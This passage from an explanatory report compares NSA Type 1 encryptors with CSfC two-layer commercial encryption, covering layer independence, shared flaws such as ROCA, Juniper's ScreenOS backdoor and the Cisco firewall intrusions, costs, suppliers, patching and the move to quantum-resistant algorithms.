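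Foreign governments can buy many of the same commercial gateways on the open market, with the same Common Criteria certificates. Under the present rule, however, an ally that bought two of these gateways and followed the multi-site package exactly could not own its end of a CSfC link with the United States. It could own a TACLANE if the US government agreed to release one, even though that device is much more tightly controlled.

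## When two layers count as independent

The argument for CSfC's two layers is that either product would protect the data by itself if it worked properly, and that a flaw in one is unlikely to be in the other. An attacker therefore needs a separate way to break each layer, though the two breaks need not happen at the same time. NSA says it requires diverse products to make it less likely that a single vulnerability will expose protected information.

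The argument for two layers assumes that the two products will have different flaws, which is doubtful. Gateways from different brands may still contain the same chip, the same software library or the same misreading of a standard. A single fault that defeats several protections at once is called a common-cause failure, and the value of a second layer depends mostly on how likely such a fault is.

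### What cryptographers have proved

A cascade is two or more ciphers applied in sequence, each with an independent key. In 1985 Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich published a proof that a cascade is at least as hard to break as any of its ciphers. *Cascade Ciphers* (Maurer and Massey, 1993) showed that the proof works only if the attacker can't exploit knowledge of which messages are likely. Real attackers usually can, and most successful attacks in history have relied on that knowledge.

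Their counterexample uses an alphabet of four letters and a sender who only ever sends A or B. The first cipher turns A into C and B into D whatever the key, so it hides nothing. Used alone, the second cipher hides this sender's messages perfectly, because a secret key determines which of A and B becomes C and which becomes D. But it always turns C into A and D into B, so when it is placed after the first cipher, it restores the original message. Real ciphers are very unlikely to cancel out like this, but the example rules out a general guarantee that two layers are at least as secure as the stronger one alone.

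Maurer and Massey could still prove that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher, the one that acts on the readable message. In CSfC that is the inner encryptor's cipher. An attacker who is given every key except the first can strip off the later layers and is left with the problem of breaking the first cipher. The extra keys can't make the job harder, so breaking the cascade without them must be at least as hard as breaking the first cipher alone.

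This proof needs independent keys, because otherwise the keys the attacker receives might reveal something about the missing one. Some ciphers add a stream of secret bits to the message, so applying such a cipher twice with the same key returns the original message.

A second layer also adds little protection against an attacker who tries every key. Given a message and its doubly encrypted form, the attacker can encrypt the message under every possible first key, decrypt the ciphertext under every possible second key, and look for matching results. This takes only about twice as many trials as attacking one cipher, though it needs an enormous amount of memory. The attack doesn't threaten CSfC, because nobody can try every 256-bit AES key even once, and CSfC uses the second layer to protect data if one of the products is faulty.

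The theorems don't cover faulty products. They treat a cipher as a mathematical function and assume its keys are random. If two gateways contain the same poor random-number generator, an attacker may be able to guess both keys. A gateway might also let an intruder log in and copy its keys, or send data out unencrypted. These failures expose secrets without breaking a cipher, so they don't contradict the theorems. And because both CSfC tunnels use AES, a mathematical breakthrough against AES could weaken both, however different the products are.

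### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose each product has a probability *p* of containing a flaw that a certain attacker can exploit, and that a fraction *b* of this risk comes from causes the two products share. A shared flaw, which has probability *b·p*, opens both layers at once. Each product may also have a flaw of its own, with probability *(1 − b)·p*, and the chance that both do is the square of that. The probability that both layers fail is therefore about

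*b·p + ((1 − b)·p)²*

The table uses invented figures, with *p* = 0.01 for each product, to illustrate how the result changes with *b*.

| Shared fraction of the risk (*b*) | Probability that both layers fail | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 1 in 925 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 1 in 100 |

If the products share only a hundredth of their risk, the chance of losing both layers is twice what it would be for fully independent products. If they share a tenth, it is eleven times as high as for independent products, and the shared risk accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Adding a third product with the same shared weakness would then lower the chance of losing every layer only from 0.0011 to 0.0010.

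A single product that experts have examined much more thoroughly might have a *p* of 0.001. Two fully independent commercial products, each ten times as likely to be flawed, would together be ten times safer than this single product. If they shared a tenth of their risk, they would be slightly less safe than the single product. The two options are equally safe when the shared fraction is about 9 percent. On this reasoning, the choice between Type 1 and CSfC depends on how much NSA's examination improves a single device and how much risk two commercial products share, and NSA has published neither number.

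The formula also treats flaws as random, but attackers choose where to look. Someone who finds a flaw in one popular gateway will probably check other makers' products for it, so attackers may find shared flaws first.

### How often separate teams make the same mistake

Software engineers have tried to measure how often separately written programs fail together. They wanted to know whether an aircraft or a nuclear reactor could rely on several versions of a program running side by side and use the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known test. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

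The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, though they could consult any reference books. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

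Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher than expected, so chance can't explain it.

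CSfC uses two products, and the published counts also let us calculate how often pairs of programs failed together. The average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. The average pair failed together on about 13, compared with about 0.4 expected if their failures were independent. Adding a second program therefore removed 98 percent of the failures, but more than 30 times as many remained as would have if the programs had failed independently.

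About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. In one case, several students checking whether three points lay on a straight line remembered that the angle between them might be zero but forgot that it might be 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher did not cause them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes.

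They also suggested that ordinary testing may catch one-off slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, laboratory evaluation could improve each CSfC product while leaving in place the flaws that two products are most likely to share.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program and that their result might not extend to others. Advocates of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes.

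In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the agents the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical error, working out the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The same errors appeared across models and languages, so this superficial variety had not produced different mistakes. Even so, taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

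Both experiments support using a second layer, but they undermine the practice of estimating its benefit by multiplying two small probabilities. They don't supply a value of *b* for encryptors, because VPN gateways are far larger than the programs tested and their makers work from the same internet standards and protection profiles. The experiments also drew their inputs at random, whereas an attacker who discovers one input that defeats both gateways can send it every time. An attacker who finds a different flaw in each gateway doesn't need a common input.

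Measuring *b* directly is also impractical for very reliable products. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. Testing encryptors is harder still because many security failures are invisible.

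### NSA's rule on manufacturers

Since nobody can measure independence, NSA uses a rule of thumb and accepts two layers as independent if different manufacturers make the products in them. The rule is easy to apply, and it deals with some obvious shared causes of failure, such as a company that reuses its own code or an intruder who gets into one company's factory.

One manufacturer may supply both layers if NSA decides, from evidence the manufacturer submits, that the two products are sufficiently independent. The manufacturer must document the similarities and differences between the products' cryptographic hardware, operating systems, cryptographic libraries and development teams. NSA treats a significant difference between the two code bases as a fundamental requirement. The manufacturer must also document how it keeps supply-chain risk no greater than it would be with two vendors.

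All the single-manufacturer approvals NSA listed in mid-2026 were for stored data. Samsung, for instance, has approval to pair the encryption built into its Galaxy phones with its Knox program for encrypting files. Curtiss-Wright has approval for a storage unit with one layer in hardware and one in software. NSA's December 2020 *Components List* also included approvals for Cisco to supply both layers of multi-site and mobile systems, but these no longer appear.

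Under the published rule, a company that supplies both layers must disclose whether the layers share a library or an encryption chip. Two companies that buy the same library or chip from a third don't have to make that comparison, because layers from different manufacturers already count as independent. Agencies must assess the supply chain of each component, but checking one product at a time could easily miss a part that two products share.

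For example, the gateways on the 2020 list included a product from PacStar, a maker of portable communications equipment, that ran Cisco's virtual firewall software. If different vendor names were enough, an agency could have paired it with a Cisco firewall and had much the same software in both layers. NSA might well have refused that pairing, since the product's entry mentioned Cisco, but a shared library deep inside two products would be much harder to notice.

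### How the rule fares against real flaws

In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw of this sort, known as ROCA, in a software library that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library generated RSA keys from prime numbers that followed a pattern, and anyone who noticed the pattern could work out some private keys from the matching public ones. Several computer makers had put the chips in their laptops, and Estonia had put them in about 750,000 national identity cards. The chips had passed Common Criteria evaluation at a high level, and the flaw had gone unnoticed for at least five years.

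Two gateways from different manufacturers could both have used such a chip to create the keys that prove their identity. An attacker could then have impersonated both, and NSA's rule on manufacturers would not have revealed the problem. The stricter procedure for a single manufacturer probably would have, because it explicitly covers cryptographic libraries. The researchers' attack was practical against RSA keys of 1,024 and 2,048 bits but not against the 3,072-bit keys that NSA requires for CSfC. The key length, not the second layer, would therefore have protected an agency with two affected gateways.

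The rule works better against sabotage inside one company. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change let anyone who knew a certain password log in as an administrator. Another, present since 2012, let anyone with the right secret decrypt the firewall's VPN traffic. That secret would have decrypted both layers if an agency had used ScreenOS for both, but a gateway from another company in one layer would have kept the traffic encrypted.

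Juniper also sold gateways that ran a different operating system, Junos, and it reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with those. A ScreenOS gateway paired with a Junos one might therefore have stayed secure too. But someone who could alter the source code of one Juniper product might have been able to reach the other, so it makes sense for NSA to ask a manufacturer that supplies both layers about its supply chain as well as its code.

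The decryption backdoor also points to a cause of failure that two layers can share no matter which manufacturers are chosen. The intruder had exploited Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers whose output is predictable to anyone who knows a secret about one of its constants. NIST had published Dual EC as a standard and withdrew it in 2014, after press reports that NSA had deliberately weakened it. Two honest manufacturers who followed the standard and used its recommended constants would both have relied on whoever chose those constants.

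More recent attacks involved products on the Components List. On 25 September 2025, CISA (2025), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for signs of intrusion. An advanced attacker had been exploiting previously unknown flaws, and the intrusions could survive reboots and software upgrades. Early reports suggested that newer equipment was in less danger. SiliconANGLE's *CISA instructs federal agencies to patch new flaws in Cisco firewall devices* (2025) tied the attacks to models in the older ASA 5500-X series that lacked Secure Boot, a feature that checks a device's software as it starts. Some versions of the newer Firepower line had the same flaws, but Secure Boot on those devices would detect the known form of tampering, according to the official text in HSToday's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise*.

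Seven months later, the newer equipment was found to be exposed as well. Cisco (2026) reported that the same attacker had a second way of staying inside a firewall, which could survive the September patches. Six of the seven product families it named as affected were among the VPN gateways on NSA's list in mid-2026. The listed software versions, ASA 9.20 and FTD 7.4, needed new fixes. Cisco advised customers with a compromised device to replace all its passwords, certificates and keys.

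None of this shows that anyone broke into a CSfC system. The attackers first got in through a web server that the firewalls run for VPN users, and a gateway that only links fixed sites may not need that server. If they had taken over an outer gateway, they would still have had to get through the inner one. They would have needed a different flaw if the inner gateway came from another manufacturer, which is the purpose of having two layers. If both gateways were Cisco firewalls, the attackers could have tried the same method again from the gray network.

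The affected firewalls also show why NSA asks about more than product names when a single manufacturer supplies both layers. Cisco sells ASA and FTD as separate software products, and each has its own entries on the Components List. The attackers got in through flaws that affected both products, and the hidden code was in FXOS, the base operating system beneath them. A manufacturer that proposed such a pair would have to disclose the shared operating system, and NSA would have good reason to reject the pair.

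The rule doesn't address operators' mistakes. CISA warned in its *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* that several organisations believed they had installed the necessary updates but were still running versions that were too old. If one team maintains both layers and misunderstands what counts as up to date, both gateways may stay vulnerable even though they come from different companies and share no code.

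## What each model costs, how long it takes and who can supply it

CSfC isn't automatically cheaper than Type 1, even though it uses ordinary commercial equipment, because its two layers of encryption mean at least two products to buy, patch and support. The total cost has four parts. Someone pays once to develop a product and get it evaluated. An agency then pays for each unit, for integrating the equipment into a working system, and for running that system and keeping it approved every year. Most of the public figures come from companies that sell one or both options, and a company can make either programme look cheap by quoting only one of the four costs.

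### Development and evaluation

The government sponsor of a new Type 1 encryptor usually pays for both its development and its certification, according to Curtiss-Wright, which sells equipment for both programmes. Later buyers of a certified device such as the KG-204 don't pay those costs again. An agency that needs a modified version has to pay for new engineering and risks delays.

Estimates of the cost are vague. Davis (2019), in *Protecting top-secret data with NSA-approved COTS encryption*, wrote that Type 1 certification had typically required "multiple years and millions of dollars", whereas CSfC took months and cost a fraction as much. The article gives no dollar figure for any particular device. Davis managed storage products at Curtiss-Wright and was promoting one that had just qualified for CSfC.

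The maker of a commercial product pays to develop it and can recover the money from private customers as well as the government. The maker also negotiates a fee with the laboratory that evaluates the product. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of NIAP by the US Congress's auditing agency, found that this fee varied with the laboratory and the depth of the evaluation. Makers sometimes paid more because they submitted features for evaluation that agencies didn't need. Evaluation could cost less if a few modules performed all of a product's security functions, because the laboratory might then have less to examine.

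NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered software flaws and that each evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But NIAP had not collected data on these flaws, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the products' makers. GAO therefore could not measure how much the evaluations improved security in return for their fees.

### How long approval takes

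Curtiss-Wright cites an unnamed developer's estimate that a Type 1 encryptor for stored data takes 18 months to two years to develop and certify. This is the most specific figure any of the vendors gives, but a single estimate doesn't show how much the time varies.

NSA's requirements can also delay a programme already under way. The US Army is developing a new device for loading keys into encryptors, the Next Generation Load Device-Medium. According to HigherGov, a company that compiles information on government spending, the programme slipped in fiscal year 2025 because NSA required changes to the hardware's security and because integration costs rose. The Army put off its first purchases until fiscal year 2026. Because the delay had two causes, it is unclear how much of it came from NSA's changes alone.

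NSA says that a NIAP evaluation of a commercial product can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180. Evaluations take longer if the product is large or complex, or if its maker still has to produce much of the evidence. There may also be a delay if a laboratory has no staff free. Evaluations in other countries can also take longer.

Those limits don't include the time the maker spends preparing beforehand or the time NSA takes afterwards to decide whether to list the product. In 2006, laboratory officials told GAO that makers spent an average of about six months completing the documents before testing could begin. Makers that kept their documents up to date could get through later evaluations faster.

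GAO also found that makers and laboratories measured the length of an evaluation differently. Makers counted from the decision to seek a certificate until they received it, while laboratories counted only from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. NIAP now requires products to meet a protection profile, which it didn't in 2006, so the old durations may no longer apply. The starting date still matters, because a maker that needs six months to prepare and then uses the full 180 days will wait about a year for its certificate.

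NSA's decision takes additional time. Shift5, a company that sells software for defence and transport systems, received its NIAP certificate for a disk-encryption product on 31 October 2025. Eight months later, on 30 June, Shift5 (2026) announced that the product had joined the Components List. The company may have waited to publicise the listing, so the true gap could be shorter.

An agency that can use existing equipment can order a certified Type 1 encryptor straight away, but a CSfC solution needs a design, testing and registration even if every component is already on the CSfC components list. General Dynamics, which sells Type 1 encryptors, says the design can take several months and registration even longer. CSfC is therefore faster mainly for bringing new technology into classified use, and an agency that only wants to connect two offices may find Type 1 quicker.

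### Equipment prices

Viasat, a rival of General Dynamics, publishes list prices for its Type 1 network encryptors. The table draws on Viasat's *KG-250X Product Family MSRP Price List* (2025), *KG-250XS Product Family MSRP Price List* (2026) and *IPS-250X Product Family MSRP Price List* (2026).

| Encryptor | Main difference | List price | Date of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-250XS | Weighs 0.65 pounds | $12,520 | February 2026 |
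| KG-250X | Standard model | $13,860 | October 2025 |
| KG-250X-FC | Accepts fibre and copper cables | $15,120 | October 2025 |
| KG-250X-M | Rugged military connectors | $26,510 | October 2025 |
| IPS-250X | Secret and below, with lighter handling rules | $15,760 | June 2026 |

Viasat advertises volume discounts, so large orders may cost less per unit. The price of a KG-250X includes a three-year warranty, training for two people and management software that Viasat values at $5,000. Viasat charges another $1,000 to prepare a unit for Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, NATO or a coalition partner.

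The IPS-250X has lighter handling rules than the standard KG-250X but costs $1,900 more. Some of the difference may be a general price increase, because the IPS-250X price list is eight months newer. A buyer would have to recover the extra money through easier storage and transport.

In an old, undated brochure, *TACLANE® Encryptor (KG-175)*, General Dynamics offered a TACLANE-Micro for $6,950 to customers who traded in an older model, and put the saving at about $3,000. That implies a full price of roughly $10,000.

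CSfC equipment is harder to price because an agency can choose from many products, and NSA's Components List gives no prices. A Type 1 link between two sites needs a KG-250X at each end, and the pair costs $27,720 at list price. The same link under CSfC needs four gateways, an inner and an outer one at each site. These would have to average less than $6,930 each to cost less than the Type 1 pair, and the agency would still have to pay for firewalls, monitoring equipment and a way to issue certificates.

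Differences in speed complicate the price comparison. A KG-250X handles 200 megabits per second in both directions combined, while the gateways on NSA's list range from small branch-office firewalls to data-centre machines. An agency with heavy traffic should compare equipment of the same speed, and may find the cheapest encryptor of either kind too slow.

### Integration and yearly upkeep

An encryptor may be a small part of the cost of the equipment an agency buys. Curtiss-Wright says that the two Type 1 encryptors in one of its storage units account for 19 percent of the unit's cost, so cheaper encryptors would save the customer less than that. Curtiss-Wright has a reason to understate the encryptors' share because it makes the rest of the unit, but a customer using CSfC would also need a chassis, a processor and drives.

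Expert help can cost more than the equipment. Viasat charges $700 an hour for engineers to help design a network around its encryptors, so 20 hours of help costs more than a standard KG-250X. A one-day class for up to ten people costs $6,330 at Viasat's own site, and sending the instructor to an American customer adds $10,780.

CSfC generally needs more integration than Type 1. AFCEA's sponsored article *NSA Type 1 Products vs. Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)* promotes CSfC but acknowledges that a proper solution needs at least half a dozen components from different vendors. (AFCEA is a professional association for military communications and electronics.) A second agency that builds the same system has to repeat much of the integration and testing, whereas one certification serves all customers of a Type 1 product.

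CSfC can also save money on protecting cables. Some agencies run classified cables through guarded or alarmed conduits, known as a protected distribution system. NSA sees a strong business case for replacing these with CSfC, because the conduits may cost more and be harder to manage when combined with controlled cryptographic items. It notes that requirements vary and advises agencies to do their own cost analysis.

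Viasat will extend a KG-250X's warranty beyond the first three years for $1,130 a year, up to a total of seven years. Over seven years, the device and its warranty cost $18,380, or about $2,630 a year, excluding the cost of the custodian who accounts for the device and the staff who manage its keys.

CSfC customers must pay for software licences and support, install patches on two sets of products, and renew their registration, usually every year. They must also replace equipment on NSA's timetable. NSA no longer accepts products on its *Archived Components List* in new registrations, and existing customers have two years from the date a product is removed from the current list to switch to one that is still on it, even if the old one still works.

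### The vendors' rival claims

General Dynamics and the promoters of CSfC draw opposite conclusions from these costs. In its online quiz *Test Your Knowledge*, General Dynamics Mission Systems tells customers that CSfC components tend to be cheaper individually but that the complete solution costs more over its life. It attributes the higher cost to yearly licences, re-registration, regular maintenance and support from several suppliers. It also says commercial products typically come with less than a year of warranty, compared with three to five years for Type 1.

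The sponsored article published by AFCEA says that CSfC costs more than Type 1 at first but becomes much cheaper after several years. It argues that staff who know commercial networks usually need no special training, that the equipment needs less guarding, and that an agency can use any common internet connection. It also says that Type 1 often ties customers to certain satellite networks or to expensive dedicated lines.

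The two sides disagree less about the initial cost than they seem to. General Dynamics says that each CSfC component is cheaper, but that buying two layers adds to the total initial cost. The two sides mainly disagree about costs in later years, for which neither gives figures.

Each side also exaggerates the burdens of the other programme. The AFCEA article describes Type 1 equipment as classified and needing constant guarding, but a controlled cryptographic item without its key is unclassified. General Dynamics describes the CSfC supply chain as "unverified", although NSA and the buying agency are both supposed to examine it. NSA is more cautious and promises only "potential cost savings".

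Both claims could be true for different customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping a CSfC solution registered and documented takes 500 hours of staff time a year at $100 an hour, or $50,000. An agency with two sites would spend $25,000 a year per site, which would soon exceed any saving on equipment. An agency with 100 sites under one registration might spend only $500 per site, if the paperwork didn't grow much with the number of sites. A vendor could therefore find a real customer to support either claim.

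An auditor could settle the dispute by comparing pairs of systems with the same number of sites, network speed and classification level. The comparison should cover at least seven years, the longest warranty Viasat offers, to include replacement equipment as well as the first purchase. The auditor would need invoices for equipment, licences and integrators, and records of the hours staff spent on patches, registration, key management and accounting for controlled items.

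The auditor should also count NSA's own labour on both programmes, which neither vendor mentions in its argument. One programme could be cheaper in an agency's accounts simply because NSA does more of the work.

### Who can supply each

Curtiss-Wright names three companies that publicly offer Type 1 encryptors for stored data: General Dynamics with five products, Viasat with two and L3Harris with one. It warns that other suppliers may exist but not advertise. General Dynamics and Viasat also compete in network encryptors.

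More companies supply CSfC components, but the number varies greatly by category. These are the companies with products on NSA's Components List in mid-2026, counting Juniper and HPE as one because HPE bought Juniper in 2025.

| Category | Companies |
|---|---|
| Disk encryption in software | 8 |
| VPN gateways | 6 |
| Disk encryption in hardware | 6 |
| MACsec devices | 5 |
| Certificate authorities | 3 |
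| Phones and other mobile devices | 3 |
| VPN software for user devices | 2 |
| File encryption | 1 |
| Wi-Fi access systems | 1 |
| Mobile device management | 1 |
| Encrypted internet calls | 1 |
| Authentication servers | 0 |

Ten companies supply disk encryption for CSfC, four of them in both hardware and software, compared with three known suppliers for Type 1. L3Harris supplies it for both programs. The VPN gateway market is less diverse than it appears from the table, because Cisco accounts for 15 of the 24 entries.

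CSfC also needs more suppliers than Type 1, since the two layers normally have to come from different manufacturers. Six gateway makers allow 15 pairs. Before HPE bought Juniper, there were seven makers and 21 pairs, so one merger could remove six pairs even if every product stayed on the list. In a category with only one company, such as Wi-Fi access systems, an agency has no choice of manufacturer for that layer and usually has to get the other layer from a different one.

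A category can also lose all its suppliers, as happened with authentication servers, which check the identity of users or devices joining a network. According to NSA, Aruba's last server came off the list in April 2025 and Cisco's in December 2025. An agency that still uses the Cisco server has until December 2027 to switch to a listed product, but as of mid-2026 none was listed. NSA also removed the last of Apple's phones and tablets in October 2023, which leaves agencies to choose between Google, Samsung and Zebra.

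Agencies reported similar gaps in an earlier GAO survey. Of 18 agencies that had bought NIAP-evaluated products, 7 said that NIAP's list lacked products they needed, and 10 said that the listed versions were not the most current. Even a programme open to any commercial maker depends on companies deciding that government sales justify the effort of an evaluation.

### Spreading a fixed cost over AI chips

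Development and certification are fixed costs, so each unit's share of them falls as the maker sells more units. If the fixed cost is *F* and the maker sells *N* units, that share is *F/N*.

Suppose a purpose-built security device costs $20 million to develop and certify, an invented figure that fits Davis's "millions of dollars". Spread over 10,000 encryptors, that comes to $2,000 each, or about 14 percent of the list price of a KG-250X. Spread over two million AI chips, it comes to $10 each, or about 0.03 percent of the price if each chip sells for $30,000. Even at ten times the cost, it would add only $100 per chip.

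High volume therefore removes most of the cost objection to certifying a bespoke device, but only for one-time costs. If every chip needed a tamper-resistant casing that cost $200 to make, two million casings would cost $400 million, 20 times the assumed cost of development and certification. The devices also have to be installed and inspected at every site.

Certification delays matter more as volume rises. Suppose the maker sells its two million chips evenly over two years, or about 83,000 a month. Each month of waiting for certification would mean either postponing $2.5 billion in sales or shipping another 83,000 chips without certified hardware. If certification took the 18 months to two years that Curtiss-Wright estimates, the maker might have moved on to a newer chip before it was finished.

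The maker could start certification earlier, while still designing the chip, and could easily afford more evaluators, but it would have trouble finding them. NIAP lost about ten validators, the specialists who review laboratories' work, in fiscal year 2005. The number of products under evaluation had risen from about 20 in 2002 to 142 by February 2006. NIAP planned to ask for the power to charge for its reviews so that it could hire more people, but in 2006 it needed 12 to 24 months to train each new validator.

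## How approval is kept when products and threats change

A laboratory evaluates one version of a product, and the first patch changes that version. An agency can install the patch immediately and run code that nobody has evaluated, or wait for a new evaluation and keep running a version whose flaw may already be public.

The tests behind a certificate can be out of date by the time it is issued, as they were for the two Ivanti products. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the laboratory searched public records for known flaws in early October 2023 and finished its reports on 15 December. By 1 February 2024, Ivanti had disclosed four more flaws. On 6 February the laboratory searched again and partly retested the products with Ivanti's patches installed. Two days later Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw and began to replace those patches because attackers were getting around them.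 NIAP certified the products on 23 February based on the tests of the earlier patches.

The auditors told NIAP about the additional flaws in May 2024, but both products were still on its list at the end of July 2025. NSA officials explained that NIAP had no policy allowing it to remove a product because of newly discovered flaws. NIAP revised its general policy on vulnerabilities in May 2025. According to *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, by the product evaluation company atsec, mainly "crucial" flaws now keep a product off the list. Presumably a product with known but less serious flaws can still be listed, which may be the only workable rule if nearly all software has such flaws.

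### Renewal and patching under CSfC

CSfC lets agencies apply patches without first waiting for a laboratory. NSA tells administrators to test critical patches and then apply them to every component, following local policy and the capability package.

NIAP has a separate procedure, assurance maintenance, for updating certificates. The maker explains what it changed and how the change affects security. If the changes are minor, NIAP can extend the certificate to the new version, but major changes require another evaluation. In the meantime, an agency may run a version several patches newer than the certified one, but some updates, like the one for Cisco's virtual firewall, count as deviations that NSA must approve.

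The yearly renewal lets NSA review what agencies have changed. NSA sends reminders 120, 60 and 30 days before a registration expires. To renew, the agency updates its paperwork and adds new test results, and NSA reviews its compliance again. If NSA publishes a new edition during the year, the agency may follow the old one until renewal but must then meet the new one. Every registered system should therefore comply with a new edition within about a year.

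Adding a new requirement to the package can take longer. NSA reviews the packages twice a year but publishes new editions less often. Its *Capability Package & Annex Schedule* lists a Mobile Access edition released in January 2025, and the current edition is dated March 2026. The same schedule projected the latest multi-site package for February 2026, but it appeared a month later, and the schedule gave no date for new key-management rules. A requirement that just missed one edition could take about two years to reach every system.

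NSA can act faster against a particular product by removing it from the Components List, though how quickly customers must then replace it is unclear. The archived list allows two years, but NSA also tells customers to switch when they renew, when they change the solution, or when a security risk requires it. Renewal usually comes within a year, so these instructions are not fully consistent.

### Changes to a Type 1 device

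A Type 1 device needs no yearly renewal. General Dynamics Mission Systems presents this as an advantage and tells customers that Type 1 solutions require "minimal maintenance". Without a public record of failures, customers can't tell whether a device that rarely needs patches has few flaws or has flaws that few people have looked for.

NSA's published steps for Type 1 end with certification, so outsiders have to infer how NSA handles later changes, including recertification after a vulnerability is found. The software-signing parameters are secret, which suggests that a maker can't send out an update without NSA's involvement. The people who examined the original design can then examine the change too. But an agency that learns of a flaw has to wait for both the maker and NSA, with no second layer to protect its data in the meantime.

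Makers can update the software of encryptors already in service. In AFCEA's *The Rising Urgency for Encryption Modernization on High Assurance Systems*, Viasat executive Mike Blakely describes tools that let an operator schedule updates to many encryptors during one maintenance period and then get a report on which succeeded. When the hardware can no longer meet new requirements, the agency has to buy a new encryptor. Blakely, whose company sells encryptors, expects agencies that buy them today to replace them in five to ten years.

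Operators of a large network can't replace all its encryptors at once, so new devices must still run the old algorithms to communicate with those not yet replaced. Blakely recommends trying new encryptors on an isolated test network, then at a few less important sites, and then installing the rest in phases, so that operators can undo a step that goes wrong.

### The move to quantum-resistant algorithms

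The biggest current test of both models is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), a set of public algorithms that NSA released in 2022 to resist attacks by quantum computers. It keeps AES with 256-bit keys but replaces the vulnerable public-key methods with ML-KEM-1024, which two devices use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA-87, which produces the digital signatures that prove identity. The new methods need more room, which could be a problem for an old device with little memory. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes up 4,627 bytes, about 48 times as many as the elliptic-curve signature it replaces.

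*CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) set out NSA's default timetable in March. NIAP added its own deadlines for commercial products, which atsec summarises in *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*.

| Date | What changes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant | Stern |
| 1 January 2027 | NIAP stops accepting products that don't meet at least the older suite, CNSA 1.0 | atsec |
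| 1 January 2028 | NIAP accepts only products that meet CNSA 2.0 for every cryptographic function | atsec |
| 1 January 2029 | NIAP stops adding products that don't meet CNSA 2.0 to its list | atsec |
| 2030 | All equipment on national security systems should be capable of quantum resistance | Stern |
| 2031 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant | Stern |

In October, NSA (2026) confirmed that new commercial systems must support the algorithms starting in 2027, and that by 2030 agencies must phase out older systems that can't support them. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, sets similar deadlines for other important federal systems. It exempts national security systems from those deadlines but requires NSA's director to report on those systems' progress every year, with the first report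 due by 19 December 2026.

Under these dates, NIAP will still evaluate a CSfC gateway that meets only CNSA 1.0 during 2027, although agencies will generally be unable to buy it for new systems. NIAP is trying to discourage such submissions by giving products that meet CNSA 2.0 priority in its reviews.

Not all Type 1 devices follow this timetable. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) refers owners of high-grade equipment to separate military and CNSS guidance. But its December 2024 edition applies CNSA 2.0 to every product that uses public algorithms, including those already in service. General Dynamics says that cryptographic high value products, the Type 1 devices with lighter handling rules, use only public algorithms. They therefore seem to face the same deadlines as commercial gateways.

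No Type 1 or CSfC encryptor seems to have been publicly named as approved for CNSA 2.0 by early December 2026. This isn't surprising for CSfC, because the new algorithms are still an objective in NSA's March 2026 key-management rules, and NSA wasn't due to finish rewriting its own protection profiles until the end of the year. For Type 1, Defense Advancement's *High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor Receives NSA Certification* (2022) reported the approval of the TACLANE-C175N three months after NSA released CNSA 2.0, so NSA probably certified it with the older suite. NSA may have approved later software for it, or other devices, without an announcement. NSA has kept some links between devices and algorithms secret before, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence for Type 1 than for CSfC that no device has been approved.

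CSfC's two layers make the transition easier in one respect, because an agency can protect the contents of its traffic by upgrading either layer first. An eavesdropper who records that traffic today and gets a quantum computer later must break both tunnels to read it. A Type 1 link has only one layer, and it stays vulnerable until both ends have changed. As Stern points out, a network that has converted 99 percent of its devices protects about 98 percent of its communications, because both devices in each pair must have converted (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98).

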